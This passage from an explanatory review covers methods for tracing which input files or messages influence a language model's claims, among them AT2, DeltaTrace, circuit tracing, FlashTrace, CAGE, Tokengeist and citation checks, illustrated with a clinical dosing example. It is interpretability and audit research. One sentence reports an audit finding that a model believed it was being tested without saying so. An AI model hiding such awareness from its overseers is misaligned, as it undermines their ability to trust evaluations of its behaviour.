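Neither paper settled whether attention weights predict how a modern model's output changes when a piece of text is removed from its input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) took up that question. Researchers had usually averaged the weights over all attention heads, which worked for some models and failed badly for others. In one of the paper's examples, Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, was given a football report and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It answered 21 yards, then added in a second sentence that he had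 made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it wrote that second sentence, one head put high weights on those three numbers in the report and two others put theirs on unrelated words, so averaging over heads mixes useful weights with useless ones.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

score(source) = Σ over heads of [ θ(head) × attention(head, source) ]

The attention term adds up the head's weights on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the claim. The coefficients θ come from removal experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers hid random halves of the context 32 times, recorded how the probability of the model's statement changed, and chose the coefficients that best predicted the changes. This takes about 64,000 runs but is done only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. After about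 2,000 answers, the total computation, including training, falls below that of ContextCite at 32 runs per answer.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with four datasets of questions and news summaries, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as ContextCite did with many removals per example. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

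An AT2 score predicts the effect of removing a file, based on how the model behaved on other texts. If the clinical assistant attends strongly to the guideline excerpt (C) but would have stated the rule from memory anyway, C could get a high score even though removing it would have little effect. AT2 is also trained to maximize the correlation between predicted and actual effects, and correlation ignores scale, so an auditor can use the scores to rank files but not to say that removing one would make a claim ten times less likely. An auditor could sensibly use AT2 to pick a few candidates from a long record, then remove those to measure their actual effects.

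### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a difference between two runs and traces it back to the tokens. Both runs score the same fixed answer. The original run keeps the files intact, while the blanked run replaces every token under investigation with an end-of-text marker and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The method then divides the difference in the answer's log-probability, ΔF, among the tokens under investigation.

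Both runs produce a value at every step of the computation. For a step with one input and one output, ordinary backpropagation uses the tangent, the slope at the original value. DeltaTrace uses the secant, the slope of the straight line between the two values:

secant slope = (original output − blanked output) / (original input − blanked input)

Multiplying the secant slope by the change in the input gives exactly the change in the output. In the earlier dial example, the tangent slope is zero when the lab report is fully present, but the secant slope is (−0.10 + 4.00) / (1 − 0) = 3.90.

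Steps that multiply two inputs need another rule, because both inputs may change. In attention, for instance, the model multiplies a weight by a value. Suppose the weight is 0.2 in the blanked run and 0.8 in the original, and the value is 1 in the blanked run and 3 in the original. The product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, an increase of 2.2. How much of that is due to each input depends on which one changes first, and DeltaTrace averages the two orders:

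| Method | Due to the value | Due to the weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value changes first | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Weight changes first | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 2.2 |
| DeltaTrace | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Tangent slopes from the original run | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 3.4 |

The same result comes from adding two products: the average weight times the change in the value (0.5 × 2), and the average value times the change in the weight (2 × 0.6). The tangent slopes overshoot because they count the joint effect of the two changes twice.

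Attention weights add up to 1, so a higher weight on one token means lower weights on others. DeltaTrace has another rule to handle this, which lets it account for how a file changes what the model attends to, as well as the information that attention carries.

DeltaTrace starts from the answer's log-probability and multiplies these slopes backward through the model to the embeddings. A token's score is the change in its embedding times the accumulated slopes at that embedding. Liang and colleagues prove that if every step preserves its own total, the token scores add up to ΔF. A positive score means the token made the answer more likely, and a negative score means less likely. An auditor can score a file by adding the scores of all its tokens.

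If the total, ΔF, is close to zero for claim 2, the model would have stated the dosing rule almost as readily with the files blanked. The auditor should still look at the separate scores, since large positive and negative scores can cancel out.

ΔF can be divided in more than one way. Always letting the value change first, for example, would give different scores that also add up to ΔF. DeltaTrace also explains only one comparison, between all the files being present and all being blank, so a file's score is not the effect of removing that file alone. In the simplified case with two copies of the kidney value, it gives A and B 1.95 each, as integrated gradients do. The scores could also change if the blank were something other than an end-of-text marker.

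### How well DeltaTrace did

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. In some tasks, the model must find several of the sentences with keys and numbers that are hidden in a long text. In others, it must follow a chain of variable assignments, combine facts from several passages or solve mathematics problems.

Their two main measures come from a deletion test. The evaluator ranks the tokens by score and blanks them in 20 steps, starting with the highest. After each step, the model scores the same answer again, on a scale from 1 (nothing blanked) to 0 (everything blanked). RISE is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The area is about 0.025 if the score falls to 0 at the first step, and 0.5 if it falls in a straight line.

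RISE depends only on how the attribution scores rank the tokens. MAS, short for Magnitude Aligned Scoring, also tests the sizes of those scores. At each step, it compares the answer's score with the share of positive attribution held by the remaining tokens, and adds the gap to the answer's score as a penalty. If the answer's score has fallen to 0.3 but the remaining tokens hold half of the positive attribution, the value at that step is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. MAS is the area under the curve of these values after rescaling, and lower is again better.

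On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. Its closest rival was usually FlashTrace, which follows influence through the model's own generated text. These are RISE results for some of the tasks:

| Task | FlashTrace, Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3-8B | FlashTrace, Qwen3.5-9B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
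| Find 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| Find 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.251 | 0.221 |
| Follow a variable for 10 steps | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| Combine facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.209 | 0.143 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.264 |

DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace on all three tasks that ask for several keys, on both models. On Qwen3.5-9B, it also did slightly worse on the longest variable chain. The gap was largest for eight keys, where DeltaTrace's MAS on Qwen3-8B was 0.60 and FlashTrace's was 0.43. On the four-key task, two other methods had a lower MAS. A recommendation that draws separate facts from separate files is more like these tasks than like a mathematics problem. An auditor could try tracing each claim on its own, which DeltaTrace allows, but these tests don't show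 whether that helps because they scored whole responses.

The method closest to leave-one-out in the comparison, which blanks pieces of the context separately, had a worse (higher) RISE score than DeltaTrace on every Qwen3-8B task. On the ten-step variable chain, it scored 0.47 and DeltaTrace scored 0.14.

The deletion test somewhat favors DeltaTrace because it blanks tokens with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses for its blanked run. Liang and colleagues also measured how much of the known evidence each method ranked near the top. DeltaTrace found more than FlashTrace on all ten tasks that hide keys or chain variables, including those with several keys, but with eight keys it recovered only 14% of the evidence on Qwen3-8B. On the same model, DeltaTrace found every supporting fact for 85% of 48 HotpotQA questions, compared with 88% for AttnLRP, a difference of one question.

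This last kind of test measures support, because the evidence consists of the sentences that justify the answer. When the keys and numbers are invented for the test, the model can get the answer only from the input, so support is a reasonable stand-in for influence. But HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, which the model may partly remember, so a method could score well on it by finding sentences that the model did not need.

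DeltaTrace needs two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. In a comparison on 16 examples, it took about as long as the simplest form of FlashTrace and used somewhat less memory. It also works on models such as Qwen3.5-9B, where some layers keep a running memory instead of using ordinary attention. Methods like AT2 use ordinary attention weights, which those layers don't have.

### Tracing the steps in between

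These methods all score each input, but they don't show what the model did with it. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to show the intermediate steps. These steps are hard to read from the model's neurons, the small units that do much of its processing, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues get around this with a replacement model. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the original model's neurons using "features", units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. They then replace the neurons with these features and leave the rest of the model unchanged. On an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for half of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded tokens that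 the original predicted incorrectly or that were very easy to predict.

To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and hold the attention weights fixed. The adjusted replacement then exactly matches the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently. The researchers use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each token and feature contributes to later features and to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they keep only the most important ones. By default, this removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and a fifth of the behavior the graph explains.

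*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut running alongside these two steps.

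The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by altering features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A removal experiment could have shown that the word "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model used Texas, which is not in the prompt, as an intermediate step. For the clinical assistant, a similar graph might show whether the advice to lower the dose came from comparing 28 with 30 or from something else, such as the insurer's notice (E).

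For now this is mostly a hope. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Holding attention fixed is a particular problem for tracing inputs, because the graph can show what information moved from a file to the answer but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues found that in a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect it acted mainly by steering attention. An artifact with no path to a claim in the graph may therefore still have influenced it.

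### How far full accounts have come

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team's main long-term aim had been to fully understand how models work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

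One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is the growing need to investigate incidents of unwanted behavior. Like an audit, such an investigation often requires finding out what in the context drove a model's decision. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress than complete accounts of its computation. Anthropic uses these tools in its monitoring, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

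*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. If a description mentioned insurance while the assistant was writing about the dose, that would be a reason to test file E, but it would not show that E had changed the advice.

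Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had believed, so researchers can study a network directly. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, similarly argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. If they are right, circuit tracing could work without a replacement model and avoid the errors it introduces. However, knowing what single neurons respond to would not by itself show how thousands of them combined to produce one recommendation.

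### Who can use these methods

Unlike leave-one-out and ContextCite, the methods that look inside a model need more than the probability of a fixed text:

| Method | What it needs | Work for one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | The weights | A forward run and a backward pass for each point on the path |
| AttnLRP | The weights | One forward run and one backward pass |
| AT2 | The weights, and about 64,000 runs once per model | Less than one run |
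| DeltaTrace | The weights | Two forward runs and one backward pass |
| Circuit tracing | The weights and a trained replacement model | A graph for each output token studied, plus experiments to check it |

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could use any of the first four methods. If it uses a commercial assistant over the internet, it normally has no access to the weights, so only the provider can run these methods. The hospital could run the same files through an open model instead, but the scores would show how that model used the files, not how the commercial assistant did.

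## Why is it hard to link one output token to one input?

A model produces its answer one token at a time, but most tokens do not come from any single file, so an auditor cannot trace each token to a source file.

### Tokens and claims

In claim 1, "The patient's kidney function is 28", the files determine little besides the number. After "The patient's kidney function", the word "is" follows from grammar, regardless of the lab result. In the earlier example, removing both A and B lowered the claim's log-probability by 3.90, and nearly all of that drop would fall on "28". Averaging the drop over the sentence's seven or so tokens would give about 0.56 per token, and tracing only "is" would reveal nothing about the kidney value. Long words, such as drug names, cause a similar problem. They often take several tokens, and the first one or two make the rest almost certain, so tracing the last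 token leads back to the first half of the word.

Such tokens are very common. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B reason through competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it is zero when the model is certain:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions, so one token had a probability above 99.8% at each of them. These tokens mostly finished a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. The tokens with the highest entropy were words like "however", "because" and "suppose". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other models, where the 60% of tokens with the lowest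 entropy contributed almost nothing to the total.

Entropy is still a poor guide to which tokens are worth tracing. The "28" in claim 1 has low entropy because the lab report settles it. High entropy often reflects a choice of wording. A clinical assistant may give "lower" and "reduce" similar probabilities even when it would almost always give the same advice. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens helped to plan the solution.

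Models can often predict the next token from recent text alone. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid all but the most recent text of news articles, stories, government reports and other documents from three open models, then revealed more until the model confidently predicted the actual next token. In 75–80% of cases, the model needed no more than the last 96 tokens. This figure covers only tokens that the models could predict with the full text, and it comes from existing documents rather than answers about files. The model often needed more text when Vakilian and colleagues required all of its probabilities to stay close to their original values. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that distant text helps most with predicting content words and the first tokens of words, which fits the case of "28".

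One practical response is to trace only the tokens that depend on the files. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) does this for translations. It compares the model's predictions with and without the surrounding text, then traces the tokens whose predictions change. In an Italian translation, these might be feminine word forms, traced to "she" in an earlier sentence. In claim 1, the same procedure should pick out "28".

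### Several inputs for one word

Suppose the assistant's full answer is: "The patient's kidney function is 28. The guideline advises a lower dose below 30. The patient takes the standard dose. I recommend a lower dose."

The word "lower" in the last sentence depends on the kidney value of 28 being below the guideline's threshold of 30, and on the current dose. It would be wrong if the kidney value were 45, if the threshold were 20, or if the patient already took a reduced dose. No single file is the source of the word, and how much credit each file gets depends on the method, as the difference between leave-one-out and Shapley values showed.

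One sentence can also contain facts from several files. If the assistant had written "Kidney function is 28, below the guideline's limit of 30", one score for the sentence would mix the lab report with the guideline. *TokenShapley* (2025) argues for scoring tokens for this reason, using the example of a model that recommends medication from a medical database. Its token-level method improved accuracy by 11–23% on two datasets.

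### The answer becomes part of the input

When the model writes "lower" in its recommendation, its context also contains the three sentences it has just written, which state everything the recommendation needs. If an auditor removes the lab report and the discharge letter but keeps those sentences, "lower" may be about as likely as before, because the context still includes "The patient's kidney function is 28". In that case, "lower" depends on the lab report only through the model's own sentence.

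A removal score for the last sentence alone would therefore be close to zero for both files. If the auditor scored all four sentences together, the drop would reappear because "28" in the first sentence becomes unlikely, but the score would then cover more than the recommendation. The auditor could also have the model write a new answer without the files, which captures indirect effects but brings back random sampling and paraphrase. Like the fixed-text score, the translation method above misses indirect effects because it keeps the earlier output in place when it removes the context.

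The problem is likely to grow when a model reasons at length before answering. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several linked facts scattered through a text. The model answered correctly both with and without reasoning first. With reasoning, the share of the attribution that fell on the model's own text rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of the true evidence that ranked among the top 10% of input tokens fell from 26% to 9%. A random ranking would place 10% of the evidence there on average, so the scores were no better than chance at finding it.

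These numbers come from one example, according to an appendix, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs. The paper's main text attributes the scores to AttnLRP, the relevance-propagation method, but the appendix attributes them to a method based on removal.

### FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues built FlashTrace to handle long reasoning. It scores a whole span of output at once, then repeats the attribution backward through the reasoning.

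To score a span, FlashTrace relies on a property of attention. What an attention head carries from source token j to target token i is a weight, α(i, j), times a list of numbers, v(j), that depends only on the source. The total for a span of targets is therefore

Σᵢ α(i, j) × v(j) = v(j) × Σᵢ α(i, j)

Suppose three tokens of a claim attend to "28" in the lab report with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The software can add the weights and multiply v(j), which may contain thousands of numbers, by 0.6 once instead of multiplying it three times. With M target tokens, N context tokens and D numbers in each v(j), this reduces the work from roughly M × N × D to N × (M + D). For M = 1,000, N = 5,000 and D = 4,096, that is about 800 times less.

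FlashTrace then estimates how much each contribution Z matters to the span's combined representation Y:

score = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖)

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values. If Y is (3, −1) and Z is (2, 0), subtracting Z reduces the sum from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. If Z is (−2, 0), subtracting it increases the sum to 6, and the score is zero. This subtraction happens inside the model's recorded computation, so it doesn't show what the model would have written without the file.

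The second pass traces the reasoning tokens, weighting each by its score from the first pass. If the first pass assigns 10% of the attribution to the files and 90% to the reasoning, and the second traces 40% of the reasoning's share to the files, the files' total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. The other 0.54 remains assigned to the reasoning, and further passes could trace more of it. In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues repeated the attribution only once.

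FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to trace 5,000 tokens of output with a short input. IFR, an older method that it extends, took over 38 minutes because it traces one output token at a time. This speedup of more than 130 times applies to long outputs. On HotpotQA questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6.

These are the recovery rates on some of the main tests, which used Qwen3-8B and texts of about 1,000 tokens:

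| Task | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 keys | 47.1% | 21.5% | 48.3% |
| Find 8 keys | 1.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Follow a variable for 10 steps | 15.5% | 17.3% | 51.4% |
| HotpotQA | 26.8% | 18.9% | 38.4% |

FlashTrace did far better than the other two methods on chains, where each fact leads to the next. With eight separate keys, all three did worse than the average random ranking. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that FlashTrace can miss evidence when many tokens each contribute a little, and that it can give formatting and connecting words too much credit. They advise treating its scores in such cases as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

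The evidence is much stronger for scoring spans than for repeating the attribution. When Pan and colleagues traced only the last token of the HotpotQA responses, the recovery rate fell from 38% to 16%. But on MoreHopQA, the deletion score RISE (lower is better) was 0.127 with no repetition, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. Pan and colleagues describe the first repetition as a significant improvement, but these figures do not support that. However, the deletion test covered the reasoning as well as the final answer, so it may be a poor test of whether repetition helps trace the answer.

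### CAGE

FlashTrace combines the reasoning tokens into one weighted target. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE, which instead keeps a separate record of how each part of the output depends on everything before it. CAGE can use any basic attribution method to score these dependencies. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1.

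Take two input tokens and two generated tokens:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Second generated token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The direct scores for the second generated token tie the two inputs at 0.1. But 0.8 of its influence comes from the first generated token, which itself drew 0.9 on input 1. Following both routes gives

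Input 1: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82
Input 2: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

For example, input 1 could be the kidney value in the lab report, input 2 could be a word in the insurer's notice, and the two generated tokens could be "28" and "lower". The direct scores would then make the notice look as important as the lab report.

For longer texts, CAGE puts all the direct influences in a matrix A, with one row and one column for every token. The entries of A² give the influence that passes through one intermediate token, those of A³ the influence through two, and so on. The total is

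Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because a token can depend only on earlier ones, so no route can go around in a circle.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using sentences rather than tokens. For each of five basic attribution methods, they compared CAGE with adding up the direct scores. CAGE did better in all 120 deletion-test comparisons, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the third, a set of math problems.

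The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract comes from a different measure, called attribution coverage, on the mathematics problems. Coverage counts how many of the sentences that support the answer receive close to an equal share of the attribution. An even spread therefore scores well, whether or not the model relied on those sentences equally. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on this measure.

In one of the paper's examples, a model had to list three of five facts, and the researchers traced the second and third facts it listed. CAGE also gave credit to the first fact listed. Walker and Ewetz suggest that the model was tracking which facts it had already used. If so, the first fact influenced the later choices without supporting them.

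CAGE follows every route, while FlashTrace usually stops after one repetition. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter when many weak routes carry the same evidence. It uses a similar formula for models that read images as well as text. In one picture, direct scores ranked an officer's cap 164th of 176 image patches, even though it was important to the answer. Following the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd.

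### What CAGE assumes

CAGE assumes that influence is never negative, so it sets negative scores to zero. Suppose a sixth file warned that the value of 28 might be a laboratory error. The warning should make "lower the dose" less likely, but its score would be zero, and the auditor would not see that the model had received evidence against its advice. CAGE also cannot show when a file makes a recommendation more likely by weakening an objection to it, because it deletes the negative link between the objection and the recommendation.

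Rescaling each row's scores to sum to 1 also hides whether the model answered mostly from memory. If the model knows the dosing rule from training, removing files may barely change claim 2, with raw scores of perhaps 0.03 for the guideline and 0.01 for the insurer's notice. Rescaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.25, the same values that raw scores of 3 and 1 would give, so an auditor should keep the raw scores.

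Walker and Ewetz tested the effects of rescaling scores and dropping negative ones on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen3-8B. With removal scores as the basic method, RISE was 0.186 for the standard version, 0.212 without rescaling and 0.214 when they also kept negative scores. With scores based on attention and gradients, the three versions differed by less than 0.01. In some examples without rescaling, the values grew so large that one sentence dominated the others. The two restrictions therefore keep the arithmetic stable, but this doesn't show that influence in the model is never negative.

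These tests also don't check the assumption that influence is linear, meaning that it passes through each sentence in fixed proportions. For example, the assistant might write, "The patient has a kidney function of 28 and an insurance plan that does not cover the standard dose." The lab report might account for 90% of the influence on this sentence and the insurer's notice for 10%. If the model then recommends a lower dose only because of the insurance plan, CAGE would still trace 90% of the sentence's influence to the lab report. It would point to the wrong file in the kind of case a hospital most wants to catch. Splitting the sentence into its two claims would largely solve the problem in this example.

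Linearity also describes thresholds poorly. Changing the kidney value from 28 to 29 should not change the advice, while changing it to 31 should reverse it, and no fixed proportion between input and output describes both. Walker and Ewetz defend linearity as a common simplification in interpretability research and present CAGE as a way to trace influence rather than a description of the model's computation.

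### Tracing through a conversation

An AI agent may look up records, summarize them and act on the summary many messages later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance record, both of which the agent had combined in an earlier message. Direct attribution instead pointed to the message just before the claim, which confirmed the cancellation and did not mention insurance.

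The Tokengeist method scores the sentences in earlier messages and gives each message the score of its highest-scoring sentence. It selects up to three messages, then repeats the process for any that the agent wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the message where the agent called the tool, because the agent's request determined what came back. It stops at messages from the user or the system's developers.

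Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on customer-service conversations from a benchmark called TauBench. With two attention-based scoring methods, including AT2, direct attribution found 18% of the original sources on average, and Tokengeist found 87%. Tokengeist was less accurate at identifying the links between messages. For claims with two or more sources, the score for correct links averaged 23% with direct attention and 52% with Tokengeist.

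However, the test mostly measures where in the conversation the information came from, not what influenced the agent. Language models wrote the reference answers, and smaller open models traced TauBench conversations that GPT-4.1 had produced. Even a method that only compares the meanings of sentences, without looking inside any model, improved from 40% to 77% when Tang and colleagues applied it step by step. An auditor can use such a trace to find the original record, but needs another test to show that the record influenced the agent.

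### Choosing what to trace

The part of the answer to trace and the part of the input to score are separate choices, as *LAQuer* (2025) points out. It lets the reader select the exact words to trace. The evidence so far favors different units for different purposes:

| Purpose | Part of the answer | Part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Find where a number or name came from | The tokens that state it | Sentences or record fields |
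| Measure whether a file influenced a claim | The whole claim | The whole file, then its sentences |
| Show a reader the support for a claim | The claim | A passage of about 4–8 sentences |
| Trace a claim through a long conversation | The claim | Messages and tool results |

Single tokens are useful mainly when they carry a specific fact. The whole claim is a better target for measuring influence because it includes every token that states the fact. FlashTrace's last-token test results show how much one token can miss. For inputs, starting with whole files and then moving to sentences is safer, since smaller pieces depend more on the surrounding text. In a conversation, messages are safer units than words. When Tokengeist used Qwen2.5-7B with averaged attention to trace TauBench conversations, it scored 71% for finding the right messages but only 36% for finding the right words within them.

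The recommendation for citations comes from *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four models to answer questions and cite the chunks that supported each statement. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Chunks of four or eight sentences produced the best citations in 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and longer chunks did in the other four. Using the best size instead of the smallest available improved citation quality by a median of 40%, with little effect on whether the answers were correct.

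A single sentence often lacks information needed to support the claim. In one example, the cited sentence names Alberic III, but the relationship that the claim describes appears in another sentence. Part of the measured gain from citing longer chunks comes from the scoring, which counts a chunk as relevant even if only one of its sentences is. But the separate score for whether the citations fully support the statement usually fell again at the largest chunk size.

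These scores measure support, not influence. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people take to check each kind of citation, but they did annotate a sample themselves. When chunks were one or two sentences long, they often had to read beyond the cited text. When chunks were 16 sentences or longer, the effort went into finding the relevant part.

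## When a model cites a source, did it use that source?

Many assistants put a citation after each statement, usually a number in brackets that points to a document. Whether that document influenced the statement depends partly on when and how the system chose the citation.

### Before, during or after the answer

The simplest method is to finish the answer first, then have a search program cite the passage that best matches each sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested an extreme version, in which ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions from memory and a search then attached the closest of 100 Wikipedia passages to each sentence. The cited passage fully supported only 27% of the sentences, compared with 74% when the model had five passages in its context and cited them as it wrote. The answers from memory contained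 38% of the correct facts, nearly as many as the 40% in the answers written with passages. Even when a cited passage supported a sentence, it had no influence on the answer, because the search attached it after the model had finished writing.

If the documents were in the context, a later search may cite one that the model used, but only by chance, because the search has no information about which documents the model used. Wallat and colleagues therefore call such citations unfaithful by design. This does not apply to every citation added afterwards. ContextCite and the methods that look inside a model also work on finished text, and software can cite the sources that they score highest. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this kind of tracing works on models without special training but needs a second stage of computation.

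Alternatively, the model can write the citations along with the answer, because the prompt asks for them or because its developers trained it to. The cited document was then in the context and could have influenced the statement, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it did. The model predicts a marker like "[2]" the same way it predicts any other token.

A system can also choose its source passages before it writes. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model copies out relevant passages, groups them into one set for each planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its set, which then serves as the citation. Reviewers needed 35 seconds to check an answer, compared with 59 seconds for a system that cited whole documents. They found full support for 94% of the sentences in these answers, compared with 88% for the other system. The method did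 worse on summaries of several news articles, with full support for 80% of sentences compared with 89%.

Selecting passages first comes closest to guaranteeing that they influence the answer, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training, and in this system it also sees the text around the selected passages. Of 109 sentences that reviewers judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in the next one. Giving the model only the selected passages would prevent it from using the surrounding text, but it could still use what it learned in training.

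### Checking whether a source supports a claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for human reviewers called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the source, [statement]". Reviewers must first interpret the statement in the context of its conversation. For example, "He was 25 years old" might mean that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, although the reader has to calculate the age.

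In their study, reviewers first read the statement without the source and said whether they understood it. This kept them from using the source to fill gaps in an unclear statement. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the statement. A statement failed if it changed even a slight detail or left out important context. Five people judged each example, and the majority decided. The standard does not cover whether the source is right, so "According to the lab report, the patient's kidney function is 28" passes even if the laboratory mixed up two samples.

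Human review is slow, so researchers often use an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Gao and colleagues use one to compute two scores:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A statement without a citation scores zero.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it. If a statement lacks full support, all of its citations score zero.

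Suppose the clinical assistant cites files A, C, D and E for claim 4, the advice to lower the dose. The lab report, guideline and medication list together support the claim, so recall is 1. The insurer's notice (E) is irrelevant, so precision is 3/4. If the assistant cites A, B, C and D instead, precision falls to 2/4. The rule marks both the lab report and the discharge letter (B) as irrelevant because neither justifies a lower dose alone, and the remaining files still support the claim when either one is missing. Leave-one-out has the same problem with duplicates.

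Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses sources that support only part of a statement. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with two claims, where one source supports both and another supports only the second. The rule treats the source that supports only one claim as redundant, although it is a reasonable citation. Checking one claim at a time, as in the clinical table, avoids this problem, but long passages can still exceed the classifier's input limit.

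These scores can lead to poor advice for an auditor who wants to know which sources influenced the model. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. On one set of questions, the most advanced method for citing afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, while the corresponding method for citing during writing found 37%. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing was more accurate but found far fewer of the reference citations. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. That is sensible if readers want to verify facts, but the study did not measure whether the model used the sources it cited.

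### Testing influence by planting words

A log can show whether a cited document was in the context, and the checks above address whether it supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation also requires a causal effect on the statement. For this, they propose two tests that every faithful citation should pass:

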